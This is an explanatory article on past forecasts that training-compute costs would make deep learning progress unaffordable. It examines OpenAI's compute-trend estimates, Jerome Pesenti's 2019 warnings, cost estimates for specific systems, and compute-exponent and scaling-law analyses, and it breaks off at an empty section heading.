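# Forecasts that compute costs would make deep learning progress unaffordable

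## The claim and the quantities it depends on

Between 2018 and 2022, a number of researchers and industry figures forecast that progress in deep learning would soon cost more than anyone could pay. Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence that builds a model, such as an image classifier or a chatbot, by adjusting the millions or billions of numbers inside it (its parameters) until its outputs fit a large body of examples. The forecasters reasoned that better models had so far needed far more computation than the models they replaced. If every further improvement multiplied the computation again, and the price of computation did not fall fast enough to compensate, the cost would eventually exceed every budget. Jerome Pesenti, then head of AI at Facebook, gave warnings of this kind in 2019, and a 2020 paper led by researchers at MIT gave cost estimates that ran to $100 billion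 and well beyond.

Whether the forecast was right depends on several quantities that move at different speeds, and a few terms are needed to keep them apart. A training run is the single computation that sets a model's parameters. Inference is what comes afterwards, when someone runs the finished model to get an answer from it. A developer pays for training once per model and for inference every time anybody uses it. Both consist of huge numbers of additions and multiplications, which researchers count in FLOP, or floating-point operations: one FLOP is one addition or one multiplication. "Compute" here always means a number of such operations. (FLOPS with a capital S usually means operations per second, which is a speed.)

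Researchers mostly compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed test sets with scoring rules. ImageNet, the most important benchmark in the early part of this history, consists of photographs that a model has to sort into categories. A model's error rate is the percentage of items it gets wrong.

### What a result costs

Take a "result" to be some particular score on some particular benchmark. What it costs to train a model that reaches this score is then

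cost of a result = (compute needed with fixed methods ÷ gain in algorithmic efficiency) × price per operation

The first quantity is the number of operations the result would take if nobody improved on the methods of some reference year. The second is the factor by which better methods have since cut that number. For example, OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* reports that the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, outperformed seq2seq, a design from three years earlier, at translating English into French while using 61 times less training compute. The third quantity is the price per operation, which depends on chips, electricity and how well engineers keep the chips busy.

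As a hypothetical example, suppose a result takes 10²⁴ operations with the methods of the reference year, and a dollar buys 10¹⁷ operations. The training run then costs $10 million. If researchers find methods that need a quarter of the compute, the cost drops to $2.5 million. If a dollar also buys twice as many operations, it drops to $1.25 million.

The identity is true by definition, but forecasters disagree about the values they put into it, and particularly about whether to let the second and third quantities change. These have changed a great deal. The think tank CNAS estimated that better algorithms and hardware together cut the cost of training a model of any given capability about 1,000-fold within five years, or roughly fourfold a year. Matching an existing result therefore quickly becomes cheap, but the cost of each new advance can still rise. If each year's advance needs ten times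 the compute of the previous year's at fixed methods, and gains in efficiency and price together cut costs fourfold, the cost of staying at the front still grows 2.5-fold a year.

A result is affordable if someone who can raise the money expects it to be worth at least what it costs. A hundred million dollars is far too much to pay for one more percentage point on an image-classification benchmark, but it is a modest price for a product that a billion people use. A company can therefore easily justify paying for a benchmark gain that a university group could not afford.

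### "AI and compute"

Many of the forecasts started from a growth figure in *AI and compute* (2018), an OpenAI blog post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They estimated the training compute of about 15 well-known systems and fitted a trend line. Compute grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system from Google's DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It doubled every 3.4 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year. Under Moore's law, which holds that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, the increase over the same period would have been sevenfold.

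Many accounts of the post give slightly different numbers, but the differences don't affect the argument. Synced's *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months* (2018) uses the longer doubling time because the post originally did too. AI Impacts preserves that first wording, which also put Moore's law's doubling time at 18 months and its contribution at 12-fold.

Amodei and Hernandez at OpenAI estimated training compute in two ways, both of which can be used for AlexNet. Where a paper described its network in enough detail, they counted the operations directly. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by the speed of each and the days of training, and assumed that the chips did useful work about a third of the time.

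- From the hardware: two graphics chips (GPUs), each capable of 1.58 × 10¹² operations per second, ran for five to six days. Two chips × 1.58 × 10¹² × 5.5 days × 0.33 comes to about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations.
- From the network: 1.2 million images × 90 passes through the data × 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image × 2, since each step is two operations, × 3, since correcting the parameters takes about twice the work of producing an answer. That comes to just under 5 × 10¹⁷.

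In the post's unit, the petaflop/s-day (10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or about 10²⁰ operations), the two answers are 0.0058 and 0.0054. They agree much more closely than the post's target of a factor of two or three. Multiplying them by 300,000 gives around 1.5 × 10²³ operations for AlphaGo Zero.

The source of the growth matters more to cost than its exact speed. Chips had improved, but Amodei and Hernandez attributed most of the rise to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Between 2012 and 2014, most of the results used one to eight GPUs. From 2014 to 2016, large ones used 10 to 100, and adding more brought little because the training methods of the time could not split the work any further. After that, techniques such as processing very large batches of examples together, along with specialised chips and faster connections between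 them, raised the limit. A better chip can lower the price per operation, but using twice as many chips doubles the bill, so growth that comes mostly from adding chips is to a large extent growth in spending.

"AI and Compute" argued that the growth in training compute could continue for several more years. Start-ups were developing chips specifically for AI, and the new ways of dividing up work could in principle be combined. Budgets also had a lot of room to grow. The paper estimated that the largest training runs of 2018 used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. Most neural-network compute went into inference at the time, so companies already had, or could justify buying, much larger fleets of chips than anyone was training on. The paper expected the trend to end because cost would limit the number of chips and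 physics would limit the efficiency of each one.

The trend could not continue for long. Spending that starts at $5 million and grows tenfold a year passes $1 trillion in a little over five years, and falling chip prices only delay that date. Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, two months after the post, that growth this fast would soon run into limits.

### How fast compute grew afterwards

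Growth in training compute did slow down. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered 123 milestone systems going back to the 1950s and found that training compute doubled every 5.7 months between 2012 and 2022, with an interval of 4.9 to 6.7 months. That is a little over fourfold a year, compared with OpenAI's tenfold. The paper treated the very largest systems as a separate group, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015, and found a doubling time of about ten months for them. It cautioned that this difference might be noise because the group had fewer than 20 systems.

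Over OpenAI's own window, from AlexNet to the end of 2017, the larger dataset gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to the original estimate of 3.4. The estimate failed as a forecast beyond that window. The trend line ended on AlphaGo Zero, which almost no system surpassed in training compute for years. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who pointed out that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model and the most compute-intensive system of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. With a 3.4-month doubling time, it should have taken several hundred times as much. Lyzhov concluded that growth had stalled. A longer series suggests that this was wrong too, because a trend that starts from a point as unusually high as AlphaGo Zero will look flat.

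Epoch AI, the research group that now maintains the dataset, examined the problem in *Training compute of frontier AI models* using three times as many estimates, running to May 2024. It excluded AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master as outliers because most of their compute went into simulating games, and because these two systems alone make growth look faster before their release and slower after it. Even without them, growth among the ten largest models at the time slowed to about 4.2-fold a year around 2018. Epoch AI recommended four- to fivefold a year as the summary figure and warned that the trend was sensitive to choices such as whether to exclude outliers.

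The newest figure is close to that. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated 5 November 2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. Fivefold growth means doubling every 5.2 months. Frontier models here are those trained with the most compute at any given date, which are not always the best performers. The largest known training run listed is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a billion times as many as AlexNet. If compute had kept to the 2018 trend, doubling every 3.4 months from AlphaGo Zero until Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest run would have been some 50,000 times larger.

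According to the same Epoch AI page, chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Under the cost identity, fivefold annual growth in compute divided by 1.49 gives about 3.4-fold annual growth in cost, close to Epoch AI's figure of 3.5-fold for training costs. Training costs therefore still rose quickly under the slower compute trend.

The most recent figures in the series are less certain, because the leading companies mostly keep their training compute secret and outsiders have to guess. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. The remaining models may have taken more. But if outsiders have also overestimated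 the compute used for other companies' models, the true growth rate of the last few years is lower than fivefold.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who said that progress was becoming unaffordable could mean at least three things, and different evidence would refute each of them.

One claim is that compute per training run cannot go on rising as fast as it did between 2012 and 2018. Only continued growth at that pace, well past the point where forecasters expected it to end, could refute this. Almost everyone agreed with the claim, including Amodei and Hernandez, and it turned out to be correct. But it is a weak claim, because compute that grows fivefold a year instead of tenfold still grows about 3,000-fold in five years. A trend can also end after it has already had most of the effects people hoped for or feared. *On AI and Compute*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum,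 makes this point against the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who doubted the trend's importance largely because he expected it to end soon. The essay argues that the compute in AI systems might already have passed that of the human brain by then.

A stronger claim sets a ceiling on what anyone will spend on a single training run. One run that costs more is enough to refute it, but only if the forecaster has named the sum. A warning that costs will "hit a wall" somewhere is compatible with any level of spending.

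Another claim is that progress will stall, meaning that models will stop getting better or improve only marginally. The evidence on this is how well later models perform. Neither a slower growth rate nor a spending ceiling implies a stall. Even with a frozen budget, developers would gain from cheaper operations and better methods. At the rate CNAS estimated, after five years the same money would buy what had previously cost 1,000 times as much. To predict a stall from a spending ceiling, a forecaster also has to show that these gains will be too slow, or that the next improvements need so much compute that even a factor of 1,000 makes little difference. Record spending would not show that progress is healthy either, since companies could be paying more and more for very little improvement.

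In at least one prominent case, a model improved on its predecessor without a larger training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. OpenAI had put more of its effort into post-training, the stage that follows the main pass through the data, where new techniques gave a much larger return. But Epoch AI thought that the total compute behind GPT-5, including the experiments that preceded the final run, had probably gone up. GPT-5 was not an isolated case. According to Epoch AI, most of the best-performing models in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release took less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the largest runs were growing fivefold a year.

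## Industry warnings about compute costs in 2019

Jerome Pesenti, who ran both research and applied AI at Facebook, gave the best-known warning from industry. At a conference in July 2019, he spoke mainly about how fast compute was growing. In an interview with *Wired* that December, he named sums of money.

### What Pesenti said

At the Transform conference in July, Pesenti said that the growing amount of compute needed for powerful AI systems was "keeping me up at night". VentureBeat (2019) reported that he cited OpenAI's estimate of tenfold growth a year and did not believe that rate could continue. He expected companies to keep using more compute and benefiting from it, but at a slower pace, "because you cannot keep pace with 10 times a year". He also thought that companies like Facebook and Google were already reaching the limit of the compute they could afford for one experiment.

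*Facebook VP*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quoted from the December interview, in which Pesenti said that the cost of top experiments was going up tenfold each year. An experiment might now cost seven figures, "but it's not going to go to nine or 10 figures", because nobody could afford that. He said the field would "hit the wall" at some point, and in many ways already had. Some areas still had room to scale, but in most, researchers now had to think about optimisation, costs and benefits, and getting the most out of the compute they had.

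Pesenti was right about the growth rate, since compute has grown roughly four- to fivefold a year since then. His claim about a ceiling was much riskier. He put the cost of an experiment at seven figures ($1 million to just under $10 million) and ruled out nine figures ($100 million or more), which left open whether anyone would pay $50 million. A single experiment costing more than $100 million would prove him wrong, and developers later spent more than that on individual training runs. Reading "experiment" as a whole project with all its trial runs does little to save the claim, because a project costs at least as much as any run it includes.

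Even with slower growth, costs would reach the ceiling within a few years. At tenfold annual growth, the cost of an experiment rises from $5 million to $100 million in about 16 months. At the 3.5-fold annual growth in training costs that Epoch AI later estimated, it takes about two and a half years. Pesenti could therefore be right about the growth rate and still be wrong about the ceiling soon afterwards.

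His advice to weigh costs against benefits was sensible however either changed. But it fits poorly with a fixed spending ceiling, because a company that follows it has no reason to treat nine figures as a limit.

Between July and December, Pesenti also switched from describing tenfold growth in compute to describing tenfold growth in cost. The two are the same only if the price per operation stays constant. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) gave a well-known defence of treating them as nearly the same. It argued, as Amodei and Hernandez had, that most of the extra compute came from running more machines for longer, so costs rose almost as fast as compute. NoisyStudent, a 2019 image classifier, trained for six days on about 1,000 TPUs (Google's AI chips), while AlexNet had used two GPUs for about as long.

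The reported costs of the most expensive systems do not show a tenfold annual rise, though. *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2021), a later magazine article, cited an estimate of $35 million for DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing system. Tenfold annual growth from there would have meant experiments costing $3.5 billion by 2019, when Pesenti put the top ones in seven figures. This is weak evidence about the trend, because the Go system was an outlier and the $35 million is an outside estimate. It does suggest that at least one company had already spent eight figures on a system, which is above the range Pesenti gave.

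Some press coverage turned Pesenti's remarks into a claim that AI was already slowing down. Mic's *Artificial intelligence development is starting to slow down* attributed that view to him in its headline. He had given some grounds for this by calling the rate of progress unsustainable. But in the same interview, as quoted in Fudzilla's *AI about to hit a wall* (2019), he said that "the field is still progressing fast". The most natural reading is that he expected progress to slow unless researchers learned to use compute better.

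### What a seven-figure experiment looked like

Outside estimates are consistent with Pesenti's account of what top experiments cost at the time. In January 2020 Google published results for Meena, a chatbot whose best version had trained on 2,048 TPU cores for 30 days. Using Google's public rental rate of $1 per core per hour, the Netherlands eScience Center (2020) put the cost of that run at about $1.5 million (2,048 cores × 24 hours × 30 days, or about 1.5 million core-hours). The centre considered this far beyond what most institutions could spend, and pointed out that it excluded the earlier runs needed to settle on a design.

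AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the video game StarCraft II, cost about twice as much on the same basis. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a "league" of 12 programs that learned by playing one another, each using 32 TPUs for 44 days. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) works out what an independent researcher would have had to pay to repeat this:

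12 programs × 32 TPUs × 1,056 hours × $8 an hour = $3,244,032

The $8 is the price of a device with eight cores, so the calculation only works if DeepMind's "TPUs" were also eight-core devices, which they were. Vinyals and colleagues report that each program used 16 eight-core devices to play games and a 128-core machine to learn from those games. That is 256 cores in total, equivalent to 32 eight-core devices.

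The $3.2 million excludes tuning, evaluation and the ordinary processors that ran the game. Those processors were a substantial expense, since each of the 12 programs played 16,000 matches at once on the equivalent of 150 processors with 28 cores each. But Google owned its TPUs and presumably paid less for them than its customers did. Rental prices are a good guide to what an outsider would have had to pay, but not to DeepMind's own costs.

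Some leading results cost little. On the day of Pesenti's talk, Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University introduced Pluribus, a program that could take on world-class poker players and was trained with only $150 of cloud computing. VentureBeat presented it as an example of progress that relied less on compute. Poker is a different problem from StarCraft, so the gap between $150 and $3.2 million is weak evidence of waste. Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, allows a fairer comparison because two systems were built for it. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) puts the cost of training DeepMind's DeepNash at $3 million to $4.5 million in 2025 prices, based partly on a DeepNash researcher's recollection of how long it took. The newer system, Ataraxos, cost less than $8,000 to train and learned from about 160 million games, compared with DeepNash's 5.5 billion.

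A shortage of compute also limited Facebook's products. According to Fortune (2019), Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, said in February 2019 that better chips would make it possible to translate speech in real time and to check every frame of a video for people or objects. Existing systems checked only a few stills. The models already existed, but the cost of running them limited their use.

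### Experiments that cost ruled out

Pesenti said that in many ways the field had already hit the wall. Two cases from 2019 and 2020 give this some support. In both, researchers could afford to train a system once but decided not to train it again.

DeepMind's researchers deliberately did not try several designs for an important component of AlphaStar because training would have cost too much, according to Thompson and colleagues in their 2021 article. Vinyals and colleagues do not give cost as a reason, but their account of the work is consistent with it. They chose and tuned the parts of the network by how well these performed in supervised learning, the early stage in which the system imitates recorded human games, rather than by comparing full league runs. To test what individual components contributed, they used one map, one pairing of the game's three races, and much shorter training.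 When the game's publisher changed the set of maps a few weeks before the final evaluation, they did not retrain the system, but had it play only on the four of the seven maps that it had already trained on.

Small-scale tests like these are normal scientific practice, and they often give the right answer. But a design that does worse in them might have done better at full scale, and nobody would find out.

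The other case is GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in May 2020. Its training data came largely from the web, which also contains the text of many benchmarks, and a model that has seen the test questions during training may get an inflated score. OpenAI's researchers therefore searched the data for runs of 13 words that also occurred in a benchmark, and removed them along with the 200 characters on either side. They later found that a bug had made the filter fail on long documents such as books. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) explains that cost made it "infeasible to retrain the model" on corrected data. The researchers instead looked for contaminated questions in the tests and measured how much these affected the scores.

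Thompson and colleagues put the cost of training GPT-3 at more than $4 million. They cite OpenAI's judgment that retraining it to correct a mistake was "infeasible" as a sign that the limits of compute were already becoming visible. The point is fair but limited, because the mistake affected the measurement of the model more than the model itself, and the researchers had a much cheaper way of dealing with it. Retraining would have produced cleaner scores and probably little else. "Infeasible" therefore seems to mean that the correction was not worth another $4 million, which is a weaker claim than that OpenAI could not have found the money.

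The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit in Seattle, proposed that papers should always report how much money and computing power training took alongside the model's performance, according to *The computing power needed to train AI is now rising seven times* (2019), an article on Quintarelli's blog. Readers needed these figures to weigh costs against benefits, as Pesenti recommended.

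### Microsoft's bet on OpenAI

In July 2019, the month of Pesenti's conference talk, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI explained that developing increasingly powerful systems took a lot of capital for computing power, and the two companies agreed to build a computing platform together on Microsoft's cloud. Although the investment was a ten-figure sum, it was meant to pay for years of work rather than a single experiment, so it did not exceed Pesenti's ceiling. Retraining GPT-3 would have cost less than half a percent of it. The investment showed, however, that an investor would commit that much money to a laboratory whose plans depended on more compute.

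The companies disagreed about what the compute might eventually make possible. OpenAI's stated aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a system that matches or exceeds people across all mental tasks. Pesenti told Kahn (2020), in *Facebook wants better A.I. tools. But superintelligent systems?*, "I don't believe in AGI." He thought it was a bad term and that human intelligence was not a single, general-purpose system. He preferred narrower goals, such as software that could transfer a skill from one task to another or learn from less data.

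Facebook's way of judging research also made such spending hard to justify. LeCun had set up its AI laboratory with the explicit goal of human-like intelligence, but the company's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, told Kahn that he still evaluated the laboratory by its effect on Facebook's products. Spending $100 million on an experiment looks absurd if the benefit is a somewhat better translation or moderation system, but it can look cheap to someone who gives even a modest chance to AGI. When Pesenti said "nobody can afford that", he assumed, without saying so, that everyone would value the results roughly as Facebook did.

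### Replies, and what Pesenti said later

In reply, Analytics India Magazine's *Facebook's AI Head Is Wrong. No, We Will NOT Hit The Wall* argued that researchers usually find a way around obstacles. It cited the better AI chips being developed by Google, Amazon, Nvidia and Intel, as well as Google's advances in quantum computing, and added that companies could share the cost of research by working with the open-source community. The magazine conceded that rising costs would do some harm, but noted that healthcare and space technology had coped with the same problem.

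The reply also changed Pesenti's claim. Pesenti had said that nobody could afford costs of nine or ten figures. In the magazine's version, costs might reach eight or nine figures and become unaffordable for many. This weaker claim was also a common worry, and it could come true while the richest companies carried on as before. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, described the fear that training would become too expensive "for all but the richest corporations and government agencies" in *Giant Models Bankrupt Research*.

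Of the proposed remedies, better chips helped, but quantum computers have played no part in training the leading models. The magazine did not consider that companies might pay much more.

In a December 2022 interview, after he had left the company (by then renamed Meta), Pesenti explained why new chips were slow to bring relief. A new chip takes about five years to bring out, he said, and the kinds of network it was designed for may be out of use by then. He had offered rival chipmakers money to compete with Nvidia, whose GPUs most of the field used for training. He still considered Nvidia's chips and software the best available, although what Meta paid for them had felt "like a racket".

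In a later interview, Weights & Biases' *Jerome Pesenti — Large Language Models, PyTorch, and Meta*, Pesenti was more positive about scale. He said it was "working amazingly well" and that he was "blown away" by progress he would not have predicted a year earlier. He remained sceptical about AGI and thought the field had come about 1% of the way to human intelligence. Just before he left Meta, the company had put one of the world's largest computing clusters into service. He would not reveal its price, but called it "staggeringly expensive".

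He told the interviewer that it worried him a little that so few organisations could train at this scale, but he did not see how to avoid it "given how well it works". He thought the field was still wasteful and could become much more efficient. He gave the encouraging example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator openly released soon after OpenAI's DALL-E, which he could run cheaply on his own computer.

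He neither repeated nor withdrew the claim that nobody could afford a nine-figure experiment. But he said that Meta's systems for choosing advertisements and recommending posts had paid for his entire team of a few thousand people several times over, and that the return on making them larger was "really staggering". A company with such returns could afford far more compute than his 2019 remarks suggested, even if it never believed in AGI.

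## Fitting a curve of compute against benchmark error

Pesenti's warning rested on how fast compute was growing. That growth rate alone cannot show what the next improvement will cost, because it leaves out how much the models improved. Thompson and colleagues related compute to performance in their 2020 paper, arguing first from statistical theory and then from published results that the compute a model needs rises with a high power of its performance.

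Performance here means one divided by the error rate, so halving the error doubles the performance. The compute required grows as performance raised to a power, called the compute exponent. Halving the error takes 2⁴ = 16 times the compute if the exponent is 4, and 2⁹ = 512 times if it is 9.

### The theoretical minimum

The theoretical argument starts with how much data a model needs to reduce its error. When a statistical model learns from n examples, its root mean squared error (a measure of the typical size of its errors) generally falls no faster than 1/√n. Dividing the error by k therefore takes at least k² times as many examples.

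The size of the model then adds to the cost. Deep learning models often have more parameters than training examples. NoisyStudent, for instance, has 480 million parameters, while ImageNet has 1.2 million labelled images. Statisticians would once have expected such a model to memorise the quirks of its data, but the usual way of training neural networks largely prevents this. Thompson and colleagues assumed that a model has to keep this surplus as the data grow, so that parameters increase in proportion to examples. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times examples, which gives

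k² (examples) × k² (parameters) = k⁴ (compute)

A tenfold improvement would then need at least 10,000 times the compute, as Thompson and colleagues pointed out in their 2021 article.

They illustrated the price of flexibility with a simulation. Out of 1,000 possible variables, only 10 affected the answer, and four models tried to learn it:

- An "oracle" model used exactly the right 10 variables.
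- An "expert" model used nine of them and a wrong one.
- A flexible model used all 1,000.
- A regularised model also used all 1,000, but with the lasso, a technique that pushes the weights of unhelpful variables towards zero.

The flexible model needed 1,500 observations to match the accuracy that the oracle reached with 15. The lasso brought this down to 175. The expert model learned quickly at first and then stopped improving, because it lacked a variable that mattered.

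The figures of 15 and 1,500 fit the theory, since the error of an ordinary regression depends on the ratio of variables to observations, and 10/15 equals 1,000/1,500. The lasso model represents deep learning. It needs much less data than the plain flexible model, but it still has to process all 1,000 variables, so it saves far less compute than data. This is a good explanation of why flexible models need so much compute, but it is not evidence for any particular exponent in neural networks, which are much more complicated than a regression with 1,000 variables.

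The fourth power is also not a firm minimum, because it depends on how fast error is assumed to fall and on how error is measured. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, review theoretical work in which error falls as 1/√n under some assumptions and as 1/n under others. With 1/n, the same argument gives an exponent of 2. A footnote in the 2020 paper justifies applying the theory to classification by relating the classification error rate to the mean squared error. But if the root mean squared error falls as 1/√n, the mean squared error falls as 1/n, and the exponent is again 2. Thompson and colleagues called their calculation "back-of-the-envelope", and it is best treated as a rough estimate.

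### The 2020 data

Thompson and colleagues went through 1,058 papers by hand. Most gave too little detail about their computation, so they used two rough measures. Computation per network pass is the number of operations a model needs to process one input. Hardware burden is the number of processors multiplied by their speed and the training time. It is similar to OpenAI's hardware-based estimates but makes no allowance for idle chips. When a paper named a chip without giving its speed, they looked it up in the manufacturer's specifications or public databases.

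The main regression covers 51 ImageNet models and uses computation per pass, relative to AlexNet:

log₁₀(error rate) = −0.51 − 0.11 × log₁₀(computation per pass)

On this line, ten times the computation lowers the error rate by about 22%, for example from 20% to 15.5%. The exponent is the reciprocal of the slope, 1/0.11, or about 9, with a 95% interval of 7 to 13.9. Computation explains 43% of the variance in the logarithm of the error rate. A separate fit to the best models at each level of computation gave an exponent of 11.

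A different type of curve fitted almost as well. It assumes that the error rate itself, rather than its logarithm, falls by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in computation, and its R² is 0.36. The two curves are hard to tell apart within the range of the data but give very different forecasts beyond it. On the second curve, each percentage point cut from the error rate requires the same multiple of compute, so the compute needed grows exponentially with the improvement.

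The fits for the other benchmarks had to use hardware burden and relied on small samples of 13 to 33 models each. The exponent was 7.7 for SQuAD 1.1, which tests whether a model can answer questions about Wikipedia passages. It was around 50 for finding objects in photographs (MS COCO), for finding names in news text (CoNLL 2003) and for translating English into French (WMT 2014). For ImageNet, a fit using hardware burden on 13 models gave an exponent of about 14.

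An exponent of 50 would mean that halving the error takes 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion, times as much compute. The exponent comes from a slope that the paper reports as −0.02. Because of rounding alone, the slope could be anywhere between −0.015 and −0.025, and the exponent between 40 and 67. The fits show that researchers had used much more hardware for small gains, but they are too imprecise to establish how much more the next gain would take.

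### What the exponent of 9 measures

The ninth power became the paper's best-known result. In their 2021 article, Thompson and colleagues presented it as a fact about "computational resources" in general, writing that halving the error takes more than 500 times as much. Their example was NASNet-A, a 2018 image classifier that halved AlexNet's error with more than 1,000 times the computing. They contrasted the ninth power with the theoretical fourth power and suggested that the gap might leave room for better algorithms.

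But the exponent of 9 describes the compute needed for a single pass, while the theoretical exponent of 4 describes the compute needed for training. The compute for a pass depends on the size of the model, which in the theoretical argument grows only with the square of performance, so the 9 should be compared with 2. The ImageNet exponent of 14 is the estimate for training, and it is based on 13 models.

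A second problem comes from inverting the slope. The regression estimates the average error of models with a given amount of compute, but the forecast needs the compute that goes with a given error. The two are equivalent only when the points lie exactly on a line. Regressing compute on error gives a slope equal to R² divided by the original slope. From the published figures, that is 0.43/0.11, or about 4, so halving the error would take about 15 times the compute instead of 500 times. Thompson and colleagues did not make this calculation, and their interval of 7 to 13.9 does not account for the difference between the two regressions.

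Whether 9 or 4 is closer to the true exponent depends on what caused the scatter. The exponent would be 9 if the compute figures were exact and all the scatter came from differences between models that were unrelated to compute, and 4 if all of it came from errors in the compute figures. The compute figures certainly contain errors, since some are estimates based on the number of parameters. But the models also differed in many other ways, so the true exponent is probably between 4 and 9.

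Those other differences are large. Models typically lie 0.10 from the fitted line on the logarithmic scale, which is how far the line falls when compute increases about eightfold. Published image classifiers differ in design, training time, image resolution and the use of extra data, and some of their developers wanted a small, fast model rather than a record score. Adding a yearly trend for better methods left the slope at −0.11, which is reassuring, but a trend cannot correct for differences between models of the same year.

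### Controlled experiments

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on deep learning, made a more basic objection on 16 July 2020, days after the paper by Thompson and colleagues appeared. He wrote that it was amazing to devote a whole paper to how performance scales with compute, yet ignore the precise, controlled experiments and instead collect arbitrary data points from the literature. A reader later replied that the paper did cite such experiments. Gwern answered that the citations came from a revision published two years after his comment, and the reader conceded. The 2020 version's reference list confirms this, as none of its 97 entries is one of the main scaling studies.

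In these experiments, researchers train many versions of the same kind of model, varying the model size and the amount of data while keeping other things as constant as they can. The formula they fit to the results is called a scaling law.

Hestness and colleagues, at the Chinese company Baidu, used about 50 years' worth of GPU time to train models on larger and larger portions of a dataset, searching for the best model at each step. With ImageNet, they went from one photograph per category to 800. Up to about 25 photographs per category, the models did little better than guessing. Beyond that, the error rate was proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.309, and the best model size grew as the amount of data raised to the power 0.573.

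They did not calculate a compute exponent, but their figures imply one. If the cost of training is proportional to parameters times examples, then

compute exponent = (1 + growth exponent of model size) ÷ rate at which error falls

The formula gives a theoretical minimum compute exponent of (1 + 1) ÷ 0.5 = 4. For ImageNet, it gives 1.573 ÷ 0.309, or about 5.09, so halving the error takes about 34 times the compute. This result depends on the scoring rule. ImageNet's more lenient score counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's first five guesses. For the same models, the error on this score fell with the power −0.488, which implies a compute exponent of only 3.2.

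Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, put data and model size into one formula. Leaving out a correction for very small models, it is

error = a/nᵅ + b/mᵝ + c

where n is the number of examples and m the number of parameters. The first term is the part of the error that more data would remove, and the second is the part that a larger model would remove. The constant c is a floor that neither can lower, for instance because some of the test labels are wrong. If a developer divides the compute between data and size in the best way, the compute exponent for the error above the floor is 1/α + 1/β.

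Rosenfeld and colleagues also tested whether the formula could predict the errors of larger models. They fitted it to ImageNet models with at most a sixteenth of the full number of parameters and an eighth of the data. Its predictions for the larger models differed from the actual errors by an average of 4.5% in relative terms. For a language dataset, the figure was 0.5%. Both differences are small, but the largest run was only 16 × 8 = 128 times as big as the largest one in the fit. Jonathan Rosenfeld's *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) repeats the result and limits it to dense models, which use every parameter in every calculation.

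The most influential scaling studies concerned language models. They measured loss, which is high when a model gives the actual next word a low probability. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, found that loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, which is a compute exponent of 20. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted a formula of the same form as Rosenfeld's, with exponents of 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data. That gives a compute exponent of 1/0.34 + 1/0.28, or about 6.5.

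| Study | What falls | Compute exponent | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues, theory | typical error | 4 | 16 times |
| Thompson and colleagues, 2020 data | ImageNet error (cost per pass) | 9 | about 500 times |
| Hestness and colleagues | ImageNet error | 5 | about 34 times |
| Hestness and colleagues | loss on predicting words | 26 | about 60 million times |
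| Kaplan and colleagues | loss on predicting text | 20 | about 1 million times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | the part of that loss above the floor | 6.5 | about 90 times |

The gap between the exponents of 20 and 6.5 is mostly due to the floor, which Hoffmann and colleagues put at 1.69 on their data. At a total loss of 2.5, only about a third of the loss lies above the floor, so lowering the total by 1% means lowering that third by 3%. The exponent of 6.5 for the part above the floor therefore becomes about 20 for the total, which is what Kaplan and colleagues found. The match is partly luck, because the two groups used different texts.

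Gwern was therefore right about the method, but the controlled experiments do not show that progress takes little compute. They give a lower exponent than the 2020 paper for ImageNet and a higher one for total loss in language models. OpenAI still built much larger language models. A small reduction in loss can make a model much more useful, so an exponent of 20 for loss has different economic implications from an exponent of 20 for wrong answers.

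Hoffmann and colleagues also found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, as Thompson and colleagues had assumed. This supported the conclusion of the theoretical argument, but their work weakened one of its premises, that models need more parameters than training examples. Their own large language model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 20 tokens for every parameter.

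### The 2022 revision

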